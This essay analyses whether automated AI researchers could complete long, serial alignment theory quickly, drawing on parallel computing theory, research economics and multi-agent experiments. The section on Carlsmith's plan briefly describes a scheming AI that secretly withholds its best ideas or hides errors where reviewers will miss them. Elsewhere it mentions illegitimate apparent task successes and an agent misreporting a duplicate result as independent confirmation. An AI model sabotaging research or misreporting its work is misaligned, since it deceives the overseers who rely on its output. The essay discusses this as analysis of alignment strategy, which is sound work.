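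Soares expected a handful of years at most between the first rudimentary AGI and disaster. Six months would fit into that period, and three years might. But automated researchers would also speed up work on capabilities, which could shorten the period. Suppose AI becomes too powerful to control after another ten years of progress at the old rate. At Greenblatt's twentyfold speedup, that progress takes six months, enough for theorists working at 50 times human speed to do 25 years of thinking. If a tenth of that work has to run at human speed, they need almost three years, and by then capabilities would have made nearly 60 years of progress at the old rate. A plan that relies on fast theorists therefore still requires developers to wait for them, unless almost none of the theory has to be done at human speed.

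Experiments are one possible source of delay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that alignment researchers work on software, so their experiments run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capabilities research. This may not hold if the important questions concern how a model's initial training shapes its goals, because answering them could mean training large models repeatedly.

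Waiting for human decisions may matter more. A researcher working at 50 times human speed would wait about a month of its own time for a supervisor to answer a question the next morning. If 25 years of theory required one human decision a month and each took a day, the 300 decisions would add 300 days to the six months of research. Carlsmith suggests that people could review the work as it appears and step in only when they see a problem. An AI might then spend a year of its own time building on a mistake before anybody noticed, but only a week would have passed for the people. This works well as long as serious mistakes are rare and people can recognize them, which also depends on how long they need to understand the results.

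The researcher must also keep a single line of thought coherent for a long time. Somebody who has worked on a theory for 20 years remembers why an idea failed in the third year, and may notice when a later discovery revives it. An AI model can only process a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and relies on notes for anything older. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. Greenblatt recognizes that even if each copy matched the best human researcher, the copies could still do worse than a varied group of people, but he assumes for his thought experiment that this problem has been solved. The assumption matters more for theory than for routine engineering. Soares thought progress might have to wait for new people who do not share the old mistakes, and 200,000 identical researchers would all share the same ones.

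### How fast and how long current models work

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it cannot produce a token before it has the previous ones, so its writing is serial however many chips it uses. Ordinary AI chips have to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly from separate memory as it writes, which limits its speed. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering its GPT-5.6 Sol model on chips from Cerebras, which are each the size of a whole silicon wafer so that the parameters can stay on the chip. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* gives the speed as up to 750 tokens a second, and OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* gives it as up to 14 times the standard rate.

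At that rate the model writes roughly 500 English words a second, which a person would need more than three minutes to say aloud. This comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, since it may write several pages to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance. The time taken to finish a task is more informative. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports Cerebras's own test on office work, in which the faster service completed tasks 5.6 times as quickly as the standard one. If the model did write 14 times faster throughout the test, Amdahl's law implies that about 12 percent of the original time did not shrink, perhaps because the model was waiting for other programs. Even instantaneous writing would then make the work less than nine times faster. Theoretical research may involve fewer such waits, but it is plausible that a tenth of its time would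 not shrink either.

Greenblatt's factor of 50 also requires less speed than it seems to, because it includes a factor of three for working around the clock and a further gain from AIs coordinating well and passing simple tasks to faster, weaker models. While working, each AI researcher would need to think at less than 17 times human speed. Current hardware can probably run a moderately sized model that fast. The effect of faster AI is already visible at OpenAI, where researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but now see this cycle shortening to several rounds a day.

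Speedups are smaller when people stay involved. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR randomly assigned people to make a training program run faster using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot with one engineering task, and it compared two models but did not measure how much either one speeds up work relative to using no AI.

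The usual measure of how long a task AI can handle is the 50 percent time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, though the model itself may finish much sooner. METR updated its figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

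A 25-year piece of research is about 1,250 working weeks. Getting from one week to 1,250 takes a little over ten doublings, or about three years if the trend continues. But the trend describes tasks whose answers somebody can check. On work that requires judgment, Faisal reports, no model reached METR's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI systems have recently settled famous open problems in mathematics, so these failures suggest that choosing a problem, or knowing when a result is good enough, is a separate skill from reasoning deeply.

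Reliability limits long chains too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026 in which the best public models had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only an hour and a half. If a researcher gets each step right 80 percent of the time and never checks, ten steps in a row all succeed only 11 percent of the time. Checking greatly improves these odds, because the researcher can repeat a failed step before building on it. The checks have to be good, though, because in the same METR report, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

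### Why some problems cannot be split

Computer scientists have studied when using more processors can substitute for using faster ones. It can when adding a million numbers. Half a million processors each add one pair, a quarter of a million then add pairs of the results, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Predicting a cellular automaton called Rule 110 seems much harder to split up. The automaton is a row of black and white cells, and eight fixed rules determine each cell of the next row from the three cells above it. The obvious way to find the colour of one cell in the millionth row is to work out the rows in turn. Nobody knows how to do it in close to 20 rounds with a feasible number of processors, and most theorists think it is impossible.

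*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of this difference. A problem of size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a width of at most some power of N and a depth of at most some power of log N. Otherwise, it is inherently serial. The circuit's width corresponds to the number of processors and its depth to the number of rounds.

The model case is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the final output of a network of simple logic gates from its inputs. Each gate needs the outputs of the gates that feed it, so the natural method is to work through the network in order. Any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable time (formally, a time bounded by a power of the input size N) can be converted into such a network. A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for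 all of these problems. Theorists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Extra processors can sometimes replace a chain of steps by working on every possible intermediate result at once. Someone who does not yet know the outcome of the first ten yes-or-no steps can prepare for all 1,024 combinations and continue from the right one when the outcome arrives. A hundred steps have about 10^30 combinations, too many for any computer to work through. A large team of researchers can likewise get ahead by exploring several possible next steps, but the number of possibilities grows too quickly for the team to get far ahead.

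This distinction also applies to language models. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential work per token. Writing out its reasoning lets it use each result in the next step. Liu and colleagues therefore expect that more parallel computing alone will not solve many important problems, including mathematical reasoning and decisions that depend on earlier ones.

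They cite two experiments from 2025 that compare a long chain of reasoning with many short attempts. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck gave models the same total number of tokens to spend on either one longer chain or several attempts followed by a majority vote. The longer chain did better on competition mathematics at several levels of difficulty. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that on doctoral-level science questions, voting soon stopped helping, whereas longer reasoning kept improving the answers until it filled the context window.

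Majority voting is a poor form of teamwork, however. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win. With a reliable way to recognize the right answer, ten independent attempts would find it 97 percent of the time. The two experiments are therefore evidence about groups that cannot check their own work or build on one another's, and weaker evidence about mathematicians, or about AI systems that write formal proofs for a computer to verify.

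Liu and colleagues also mention limits to their theory. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so most cases in practice may still have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may need far fewer steps than an exact one. For some harder problems, the difficulty lies more in the enormous number of possibilities to search than in the order of the steps. Looking for a proof is often like this. Checking a finished proof is highly parallel, since separate processors can each check one line while taking the earlier lines as given.

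We therefore can't use the theory to work out how serial alignment research is, because nobody can write down the steps of that research in advance as a circuit. The theory does show that extra copies are not a general substitute for speed, and that a lot of cheap hardware may be worth less than a small amount of fast hardware. Liu and colleagues recommended investing in faster sequential machines and gave Cerebras's wafer-sized chips as an example, about a year before OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on them.

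### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment

Carlsmith's essay argues in detail that automated researchers could do the necessary alignment work in time. His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP first and finish much sooner with its help. He thinks this approach might also succeed if aligning a superintelligence is too hard for people alone.

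His confidence depends on whether people can evaluate the work, and he distinguishes three cases. Progress is easiest to judge when there is a number to improve, such as a model's error rate. In ordinary science, researchers can check their work with experiments and mathematics even without such a number. He calls the third case conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. These categories depend only on how people check a result, so Einstein's relativity, however original, counts as ordinary science because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

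Carlsmith thinks most current alignment research looks like ordinary science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is much less sure about automating conceptual alignment research. His examples include agent foundations work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on defining agency and on reasoning about mathematical facts one has not yet had time to work out. Human experts disagree about which research of this kind is good, so it is unclear what developers should train an AI to produce.

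This may be too pessimistic about the mathematical side of the field, where a computer can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions, though not whether the definitions are the right ones. Gödel had that doubt about Church's definition of computability. If agent foundations needs many judgments about whether definitions are right, they are a likely source of the slow tenth in the calculation above.

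To deal with the problem, Carlsmith would automate experimental work first and use it to find better ways of evaluating everything else. For example, developers could leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training and see whether physicists from other specialties can recover them by questioning the AI. They could hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Or they could train an AI on easy problems, measure how it does on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems nobody can check. He admits that these methods may not always work. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if AIs broke it into small questions and debated each one in front of them.

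The steps of this plan must also happen in order. Better evaluation comes after automated experiments, and trustworthy conceptual research comes after better evaluation, so the work that Soares considered most serial would start last. The delay might be only a few months if the experiments run quickly. The plan has a more basic problem if building a trustworthy automated researcher requires major conceptual advances, because people would then need much of the theory before they had the AI that was supposed to find it. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that it doesn't. He expects that more experimental work of the present kind will mostly be enough for the first such researcher, though he thinks the later step to a safe superintelligence does need conceptual progress.

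All of this becomes harder if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its makers to gain power. It might withhold its best ideas or put errors where reviewers are least likely to find them, which is easiest in conceptual work. Carlsmith also says the plan could fail for lack of time, even if the AI is capable and honest. He describes a frantic burst of automated alignment research during rapid AI progress as extremely dangerous, and wants developers to slow capabilities research so that alignment work can keep up. He is more hopeful than Soares about automated researchers, but agrees that extra calendar time is valuable.

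### Theories for machines to finish

In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, argues that it is worth starting a theory that would take people decades even if AI will soon do the thinking, because an AI can take it up where people leave off. The better people already understand a theory, the better they can direct an AI to develop it. Even a hopelessly incomplete research programme gives them something specific to ask for, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have few uses in the short term.

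The value of this head start depends on what kind of work people do. If they complete the first five years of a 25-year chain before AI takes over at 50 times their speed, they save the AI about five weeks. They save more if they spend the time on judgments that can only be made at human speed, such as which definitions deserve attention and what a solution would have to do. In the calculation with a slow share of a tenth, these judgments account for 2.5 of the 2.95 years. People cannot make all of them in advance, since some will depend on results that do not exist yet, but each one they make early saves the full time it would have taken later. This fits Nesov's argument, which is also more concerned with giving the AI direction than with saving it labour.

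One commenter objected that an unfinished programme is useful only if somebody gives it to the AI, and that the leaders of AI companies may not respect the theory enough to devote computing power to it. Another replied that companies sell access to nearly their best models, so independent researchers can direct the work. That is true today, but it could change if companies reserve their strongest systems for their own research.

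Another reader accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems. The reader also feared that present work in agent foundations might point in the wrong direction and mislead the AI. The first objection seems right, though limited, since Nesov shows that unfinished theory keeps some of its value but not how much. The danger of a wrong direction depends on how soon someone recognizes it. A fast AI would do five years of misdirected thinking in five weeks, but people might need much longer to recognize the mistake.

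## How far adding researchers speeds up research

A developer that cannot make its automated researchers think faster can still run more of them. How much this helps depends on how well research can be divided among them. Most of the evidence comes from groups of people, but in 2026 several teams also began varying the number of AI agents working on a single problem.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. His example is a job that three people should finish in four months, or 12 person-months of work. The work planned for the first month takes them two, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it in. Finishing on time would require four and a half people, so the manager hires two more.

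The newcomers need a month of training from one of the original three. During that month the other two do two person-months of work, which leaves seven for a team of five. On these figures alone, the larger team would finish after 4.4 months and the original three after five. But the manager also has to divide the job five ways instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. Brooks judged that these losses would cancel the time saved.

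Even after new people are trained, they add to the time a team spends communicating. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from three people to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten. Brooks treated each pair as adding to that time, at least when everyone's part of the work has to fit everyone else's. Helm-Burger counted pairs in the same way but saw each one as a chance of a productive partnership.

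Brooks's law applies to people who join late, when a deadline is close. Somebody who joins a 25-year research effort at the start has plenty of time to make up for a month of training, or even several years of it. A rush of newcomers into alignment research shortly before AGI would be much more like the late software projects Brooks described. Automated researchers might avoid part of the problem, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues have written down, but somebody still has to divide the work and test the result.

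### Several paths at once

Newcomers need less coordination if they try separate approaches and the project needs only one to succeed. During the Second World War, for example, American authorities initially supported five methods of producing material for the atomic bomb. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing one early would have been risky.

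Scherer examines when such duplication is worthwhile, starting from the economist Richard Nelson's 1961 example. An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to complete. A poor design takes $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds several prototypes at once, it develops a good one if there is one. The expected results are calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding them up.

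| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and quicker than building one, because the second often saves the air force from completing a poor design. Beyond two, each month saved costs more. The project's serial depth, the least time it can take with any number of prototypes, is 40 months, because even a good design takes 20 months to test and 20 to complete.

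The last row is Scherer's addition. If the air force stops as soon as it finds a good design, it saves money but waits longer. Scherer finds that trying many paths at once makes the most sense when success is very valuable and each path is unlikely to work. A missing theory that AGI safety depends on would meet both conditions.

Two other considerations matter more for theory than for aircraft. First, working in sequence becomes more attractive when a finished attempt makes the next one more likely to succeed. Einstein's mistaken theory of 1913, for example, contained nearly everything he needed for the final one. Second, parallel paths help less when they resemble one another. Scherer illustrates the waste with a simulated dartboard of 100 cells, each with a different payoff. Of 100 random throws, about 36 landed on a cell that an earlier throw had hit. Throwers who all favoured the same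 part of the board would waste more throws.

The air force also has a great advantage over researchers in agent foundations, because it can find out whether a prototype is good by flying it. Without such a test, a hundred separate attempts at a theory may include a correct one that nobody can identify.

### Research effort across whole industries

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving at a steady rate. They calculated research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the United States economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth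 per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41.

These figures show that adding researchers has not sped up progress in proportion, but we can't tell from them how much of the loss comes from crowding rather than from chips becoming harder to improve. If 18 times as many chip researchers did 18 times as much useful work, improving chips became 18 times as hard. If the parallelization penalty, the exponent that discounts the number of researchers, was 0.5, they did only 4.2 times as much useful work, and improving chips became 4.2 times as hard.

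The data are also weak evidence about insight. Transistor density measures progress within one technology, and engineers already had its basic concepts when the period began. The count of researchers includes everyone who refined a manufacturing step. Industry totals cannot show whether a few people did all the work that had to come first and the rest followed in parallel, or whether every improvement depended on the one before.

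### Slower change in large fields

Researchers in a crowded field may also find it harder to recognize a new idea. Johan Chu and James Evans tested this in 2021 using about 90 million papers from 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They found that when a field produces more papers in a year, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous, and the list of the most cited papers changes more slowly.

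In electrical engineering, the most cited 0.1 percent of papers received 1.5 percent of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 percent when it published about 100,000. Chu and Evans think that readers who face too many new papers fall back on work they already know, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any of them to get enough attention to spread.

Citations are an imperfect sign of insight, since an engineer may cite a famous paper out of habit while building on a new one. Fields also usually grow as they age, so it is difficult to separate the effect of size from that of maturity. Still, the study suggests that additional researchers can make a good idea harder to notice among thousands of others. The dartboard analogy leaves out this effect and accounts only for duplicated work.

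Agent foundations is far too small to have this problem. The 200,000 automated researchers in Greenblatt's thought experiment would have it unless they read much more than people do. They probably would read more, but a researcher who has read everything still has to judge which of several thousand proposed definitions deserves a year of work.

### The Polymath project

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that does not split naturally into many subtasks. He expected a group to have more chances of a lucky idea, a wider range of knowledge, and a mix of temperaments, so that some people could propose ideas while others found the flaws. He invited anyone to post small, unfinished thoughts in the comments.

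Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses generalized to boards with many dimensions. It implies that marking a fixed fraction of the cells, however small, always completes a line if the board has enough dimensions. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 with methods from another branch of mathematics. Participants in the Polymath project looked for an elementary proof, at first only for boards three cells wide.

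After 37 days and about 800 substantial comments from 27 people, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The argument also extended to boards of any width. That was very quick for a proof that appeared in one of the leading mathematical journals. The speed is good evidence that conversation can speed up a chain of reasoning, because a participant who was stuck could get the next step from somebody else within hours.

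The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how long Gowers or Terence Tao, another leading participant, would have taken alone. A few people wrote most of the comments. The participants also knew that the theorem was true and what a proof would have to establish, which is more than Einstein or Turing knew about their own problems. Several later Polymath projects stalled.

Insight and improvement are easier to tell apart in a project that began in 2013. Yitang Zhang, working alone, had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group refined his method and lowered the bound to 4,680 within a few months. Then James Maynard and Tao independently found a different method, which Maynard used to lower the bound to 600. The group adopted that method and reached 246 by the following spring. The group improved both methods quickly, but the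 two changes of method came from individuals, although Maynard and Tao could both study the group's work.

### The growth equation

Economists summarize the relation between researchers and progress in an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and N the number of researchers:

dA/dt = N^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the rate at which technology improves. The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

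g = N^λ / A^β

If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as technology advances. To keep it steady, N^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. This gives a simple rule:

steady growth rate = (λ/β) × growth rate of N

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following Bloom and colleagues, calls the ratio λ/β the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research effort in the economy grows by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.25 percent, which makes the ratio about 0.31.

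Automated AI research can produce more research labour. If a better algorithm runs the same AI on half the computing power, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many copies. Tadepalli compares such efficiency gains to population growth. In the equation, N then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress slows if λ is smaller than β, but if λ is greater, each advance makes the next one come sooner and the equation predicts an explosion.

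Estimates for AI are uncertain and differ on whether the feedback from automating research would overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that it could well do so. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. It puts the actual increase in productivity at around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and finds that this effect has been growing.

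All these forecasts apply the equation far outside the range of the data behind it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which effective research effort grows fivefold each year, and calculates that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of technological progress at the usual rate. Research effort would grow almost ten-million-fold over that decade, whereas in the American economy it took most of a century to grow 23-fold.

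### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, proposed a change to the equation in July 2026. Trammell argues that at any moment a field can use only so many researchers, because somebody has to divide the work, carry out the parts, coordinate them and put the results together. He uses "parallelization technology" for the means of doing this. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, sets the effective amount of research:

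R = min(N, P)

Here N is the supply of research labour and other inputs, and P is the most that the field can use at once. Replacing N with R in the growth equation gives:

g = R^λ / A^β

When N is below P, this equation reduces to the ordinary one. When N is above P, adding researchers has no effect until P rises. In the first section's example, the theory takes 120 person-years of work and has a 12-year chain, so it can keep at most ten people busy on average (120 / 12). A better method of dividing the work raises this ceiling, as the factory's simulator did.

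Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than anyone improves the means of coordinating them. He distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs. The ceiling never matters, and the ordinary forecast of an explosion stands.
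2. It outpaces technology as a whole, but research inputs grow faster still. There is an explosion in this case too, though it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

To see how much the cases can differ, suppose λ is 1 and algorithms take a year to double in quality the first time. Suppose also that each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but makes the next doubling one and a half times as hard. Without a ceiling, research speeds up by a third after each doubling (2 divided by 1.5), so the next doubling takes three quarters as long. If the ceiling applies from the start, the rate at which it rises replaces the 2 in this calculation.

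| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of quality | Time for ten doublings | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more (case 1) | 3.8 years | Explosion within 4 years |
| 1.6 times (case 2) | 7.6 years | Explosion within 16 years |
| 1.5 times (case 3) | 10 years | One doubling a year |
| 1.3 times | 20.7 years | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

The starting conditions and the supply of AI researchers per unit of quality are the same in every row. A forecaster who knew only how hard ideas are to find and how many researchers the chips could run could not tell whether an explosion would happen in four years or never. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, so existing estimates of an explosion's timing all include a guess about it, usually unstated.

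A sharp ceiling is a simplification, since added researchers probably become less useful gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes such a decline, which it credits to Trammell, in which a growing population of AI researchers takes on the most divisible tasks first and the remaining tasks are increasingly hard to share, so λ falls as N rises. Either a ceiling or a gradual decline would weaken the hope that a late burst of automated labour could produce a long theory in a few months through numbers alone.

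### Experiments in sequence and thinkers to coordinate

Trammell shows that AI researchers cannot avoid sequential research by running every possible experiment at once, however many chips they have. They have to use the results of some experiments to choose the next. Even if each parameter of a model with ten trillion parameters could only be zero or one, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them with present technology.

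A training run has to happen partly in sequence because it adjusts a model many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. Developers can process more text between adjustments and spread that work over more chips, but this becomes inefficient beyond a certain batch size, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. Larger models also need more operations in sequence, so there is a limit to how large a run can finish in a given time. Raising that limit requires faster chips or a better training method.

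Trammell's other bottleneck is coordinating the thinkers. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. This limit matters more in agent foundations, where there are few experiments and a theorem may depend on a definition that another researcher is still changing.

### Copies with the same biases

Copies of one model can coordinate more easily than different researchers, but they gain less from it because they tend to have the same ideas. A hundred copies may explore little more than one would. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. History partly supports him, because Einstein and Schrödinger both disliked the direction Bohr and Heisenberg took.

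Shared biases can greatly reduce the benefit of adding researchers. Suppose each researcher has a 10 percent chance of trying the right approach. If 20 researchers choose independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will try it. Now suppose that half the time all 20 share a bias that rules out the right approach, and the rest of the time each has a 20 percent chance of trying it. Each researcher's overall chance is still 10 percent, but the group's chance falls to just over 49 percent. Even a million copies of these researchers could raise it only to 50 percent. Adding one outsider without the bias might help more than adding all those copies.

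Trammell expects this limit to weaken. Developers can alter neural networks far more freely than anyone can alter a human brain, so they may eventually build teams of AIs that differ from one another in how they think more than people do. But they would have to do this deliberately and be willing to run some models that seem worse on ordinary tests.

He also expects a large gain when machines take over research from people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and working context, so they need no years of education or introduction to the project. That would remove the month of training from Brooks's example. The copies can also exchange code, records of experiments and other results in a form they can all use immediately. Trammell adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found a competitor, as human ones do.

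But this gain comes only once. The number of copies can keep growing after they all share their memories, but no further improvement of the same kind is possible. The ceiling would jump and then rise only as fast as the copies could improve their coordination, which is itself a research problem. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell suggested continuing by building larger minds instead of more of them. A single mind four times as big wouldn't have to communicate its ideas to three others. If it also needed fewer steps to find a theory, it would shorten the chain of sequential steps, which adding copies cannot do.

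### Experiments with different numbers of agents

The largest test so far comes from Microsoft Research. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents six hours to reproduce existing programs from scratch, without internet access. All the agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No manager assigned the work. Each agent chose a task, told the others, did the work, checked it and merged it into the common program. The score was the share of tests that the finished program passed.

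| Agents | Mean score on five programs | Score on pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 percent | 33.9 percent |
| 8 | 20.7 percent | – |
| 32 | 26.5 percent | – |
| 128 | 28.8 percent | 50.9 percent |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1 percent |

On pandoc, each of the first seven doublings in the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points, and each of the last three added about 1.4, so a thousand agents accomplished only slightly more than a hundred did. In the largest group, some agents specialized in merging other agents' work, and others took over when another agent failed.

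The time saved matters more for a deadline. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30 percent of the tests within half an hour, 32 agents within an hour and 8 agents within an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents took about a third of the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. That equals the harshest penalty Greenblatt had heard of, but the estimate is very rough because it comes from one program and a few checkpoints.

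*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that adding agents kept raising scores for longer when the agents were divided into teams than when they worked separately. Twenty agents working separately achieved between 60 and 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the score by 1.27 percent in teams and by 0.64 percent when working alone. With 100 agents in total, several medium-sized teams did better than either 100 individuals or a single team of 100. Some of Soares's readers wanted a similar arrangement for alignment, with a few people working on each of several approaches.

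Adding agents can also make results worse. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested pairs of conflicting requirements. One agent that knew both requirements satisfied them 98 percent of the time when it could run the correct tests. Two agents that each knew only one requirement succeeded 38 percent of the time, even with the same tests. Having the second agent start from the first one's finished work recovered much of the loss but made the work serial again. In 2013, Yudkowsky expected something similar for a theory whose parts must all respect a global property.

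Shared notes do not prevent duplication either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that could read one another's attempts while improving a piece of software. Two of them made the same change within two minutes of each other, before either could see the other's attempt, and got the same score. One recorded the duplication in the notes. The other filed its result as an independent confirmation, then posted a note claiming the direction so its teammates would avoid it, but another overlap followed anyway. Physicists had the same problem in 1925, when Dirac and the Göttingen group found the same rule six weeks apart, but the agents ran into it in under three hours.

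Better organization can help more workers contribute at once. An Anthropic researcher had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. They produced 100,000 lines for about $20,000, and the result could build the Linux operating system. While the tests were separate, each agent could work on a different failure. But building Linux was one large task, so all 16 kept hitting the same error and overwriting one another's fixes. The researcher solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the files and giving each agent a different set to compile with the new one. This is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, but it required a working compiler to compare with, and alignment researchers have no finished theory that could serve the same purpose.

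*AReaL-RSI* (2026) also found a benefit from specialization. Agents that shared their experience and had different roles wrote programs for AI chips that ran 1.9 to 27.5 percent faster than those written by independent agents. They also beat agents that shared experience but didn't have different roles.

Comparisons at equal cost are less favourable to large groups. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) let a single agent continue until it had spent as much as a group. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this took the single agent 20 to 47 hours, compared with four for the group. The group still finished 10.3 points ahead on one program and 1.4 points ahead on another, but groups had already done unusually well on the first. On a third program, with an older model, two of the group runs ended behind the single agent after breaking things that had worked. When the single agent could run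 some of the tests used for grading, it caught up with the group, so good feedback helped as much as the additional agents did.

These are mostly engineering tasks with a score. Two experiments are closer to research, and their results are less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents with one on four problems. Four agents did better on three of the problems, by 21 percent in one case, but no better on the fourth, training a small language model more efficiently. Progress slowed as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when they communicated. Making them start new sessions from scratch helped, and on one problem a team that restarted finished 15 percent above agents that kept their sessions. Soares thought a field might need new people who do not share old mistakes. If clearing an agent's memory has a similar effect, a generation of AI agents can last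 hours instead of decades, though the new agent keeps any biases from training.

In the other experiment, which concerned choosing a problem, *AI-Supervisor* (2026) had groups of one, three, five and seven agents look for gaps in existing research on ten topics, and scored how well their suggestions matched known gaps. The average score was highest with three agents, at 3.39, against 2.97 with one and 3.19 with seven. The best suggestion in each group scored about the same at every size, so adding agents removed weak ideas but did not produce better ones. Ten topics are few and the differences are small, but this is the only one of these experiments that required judging what is worth doing, and it is the one where adding agents helped least.

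### A test with a growing population

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. He suggests the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. As METR (2026) notes, the contest has a long record of human contributions, and by April 2026 AI agents had made four of the recent contributions.

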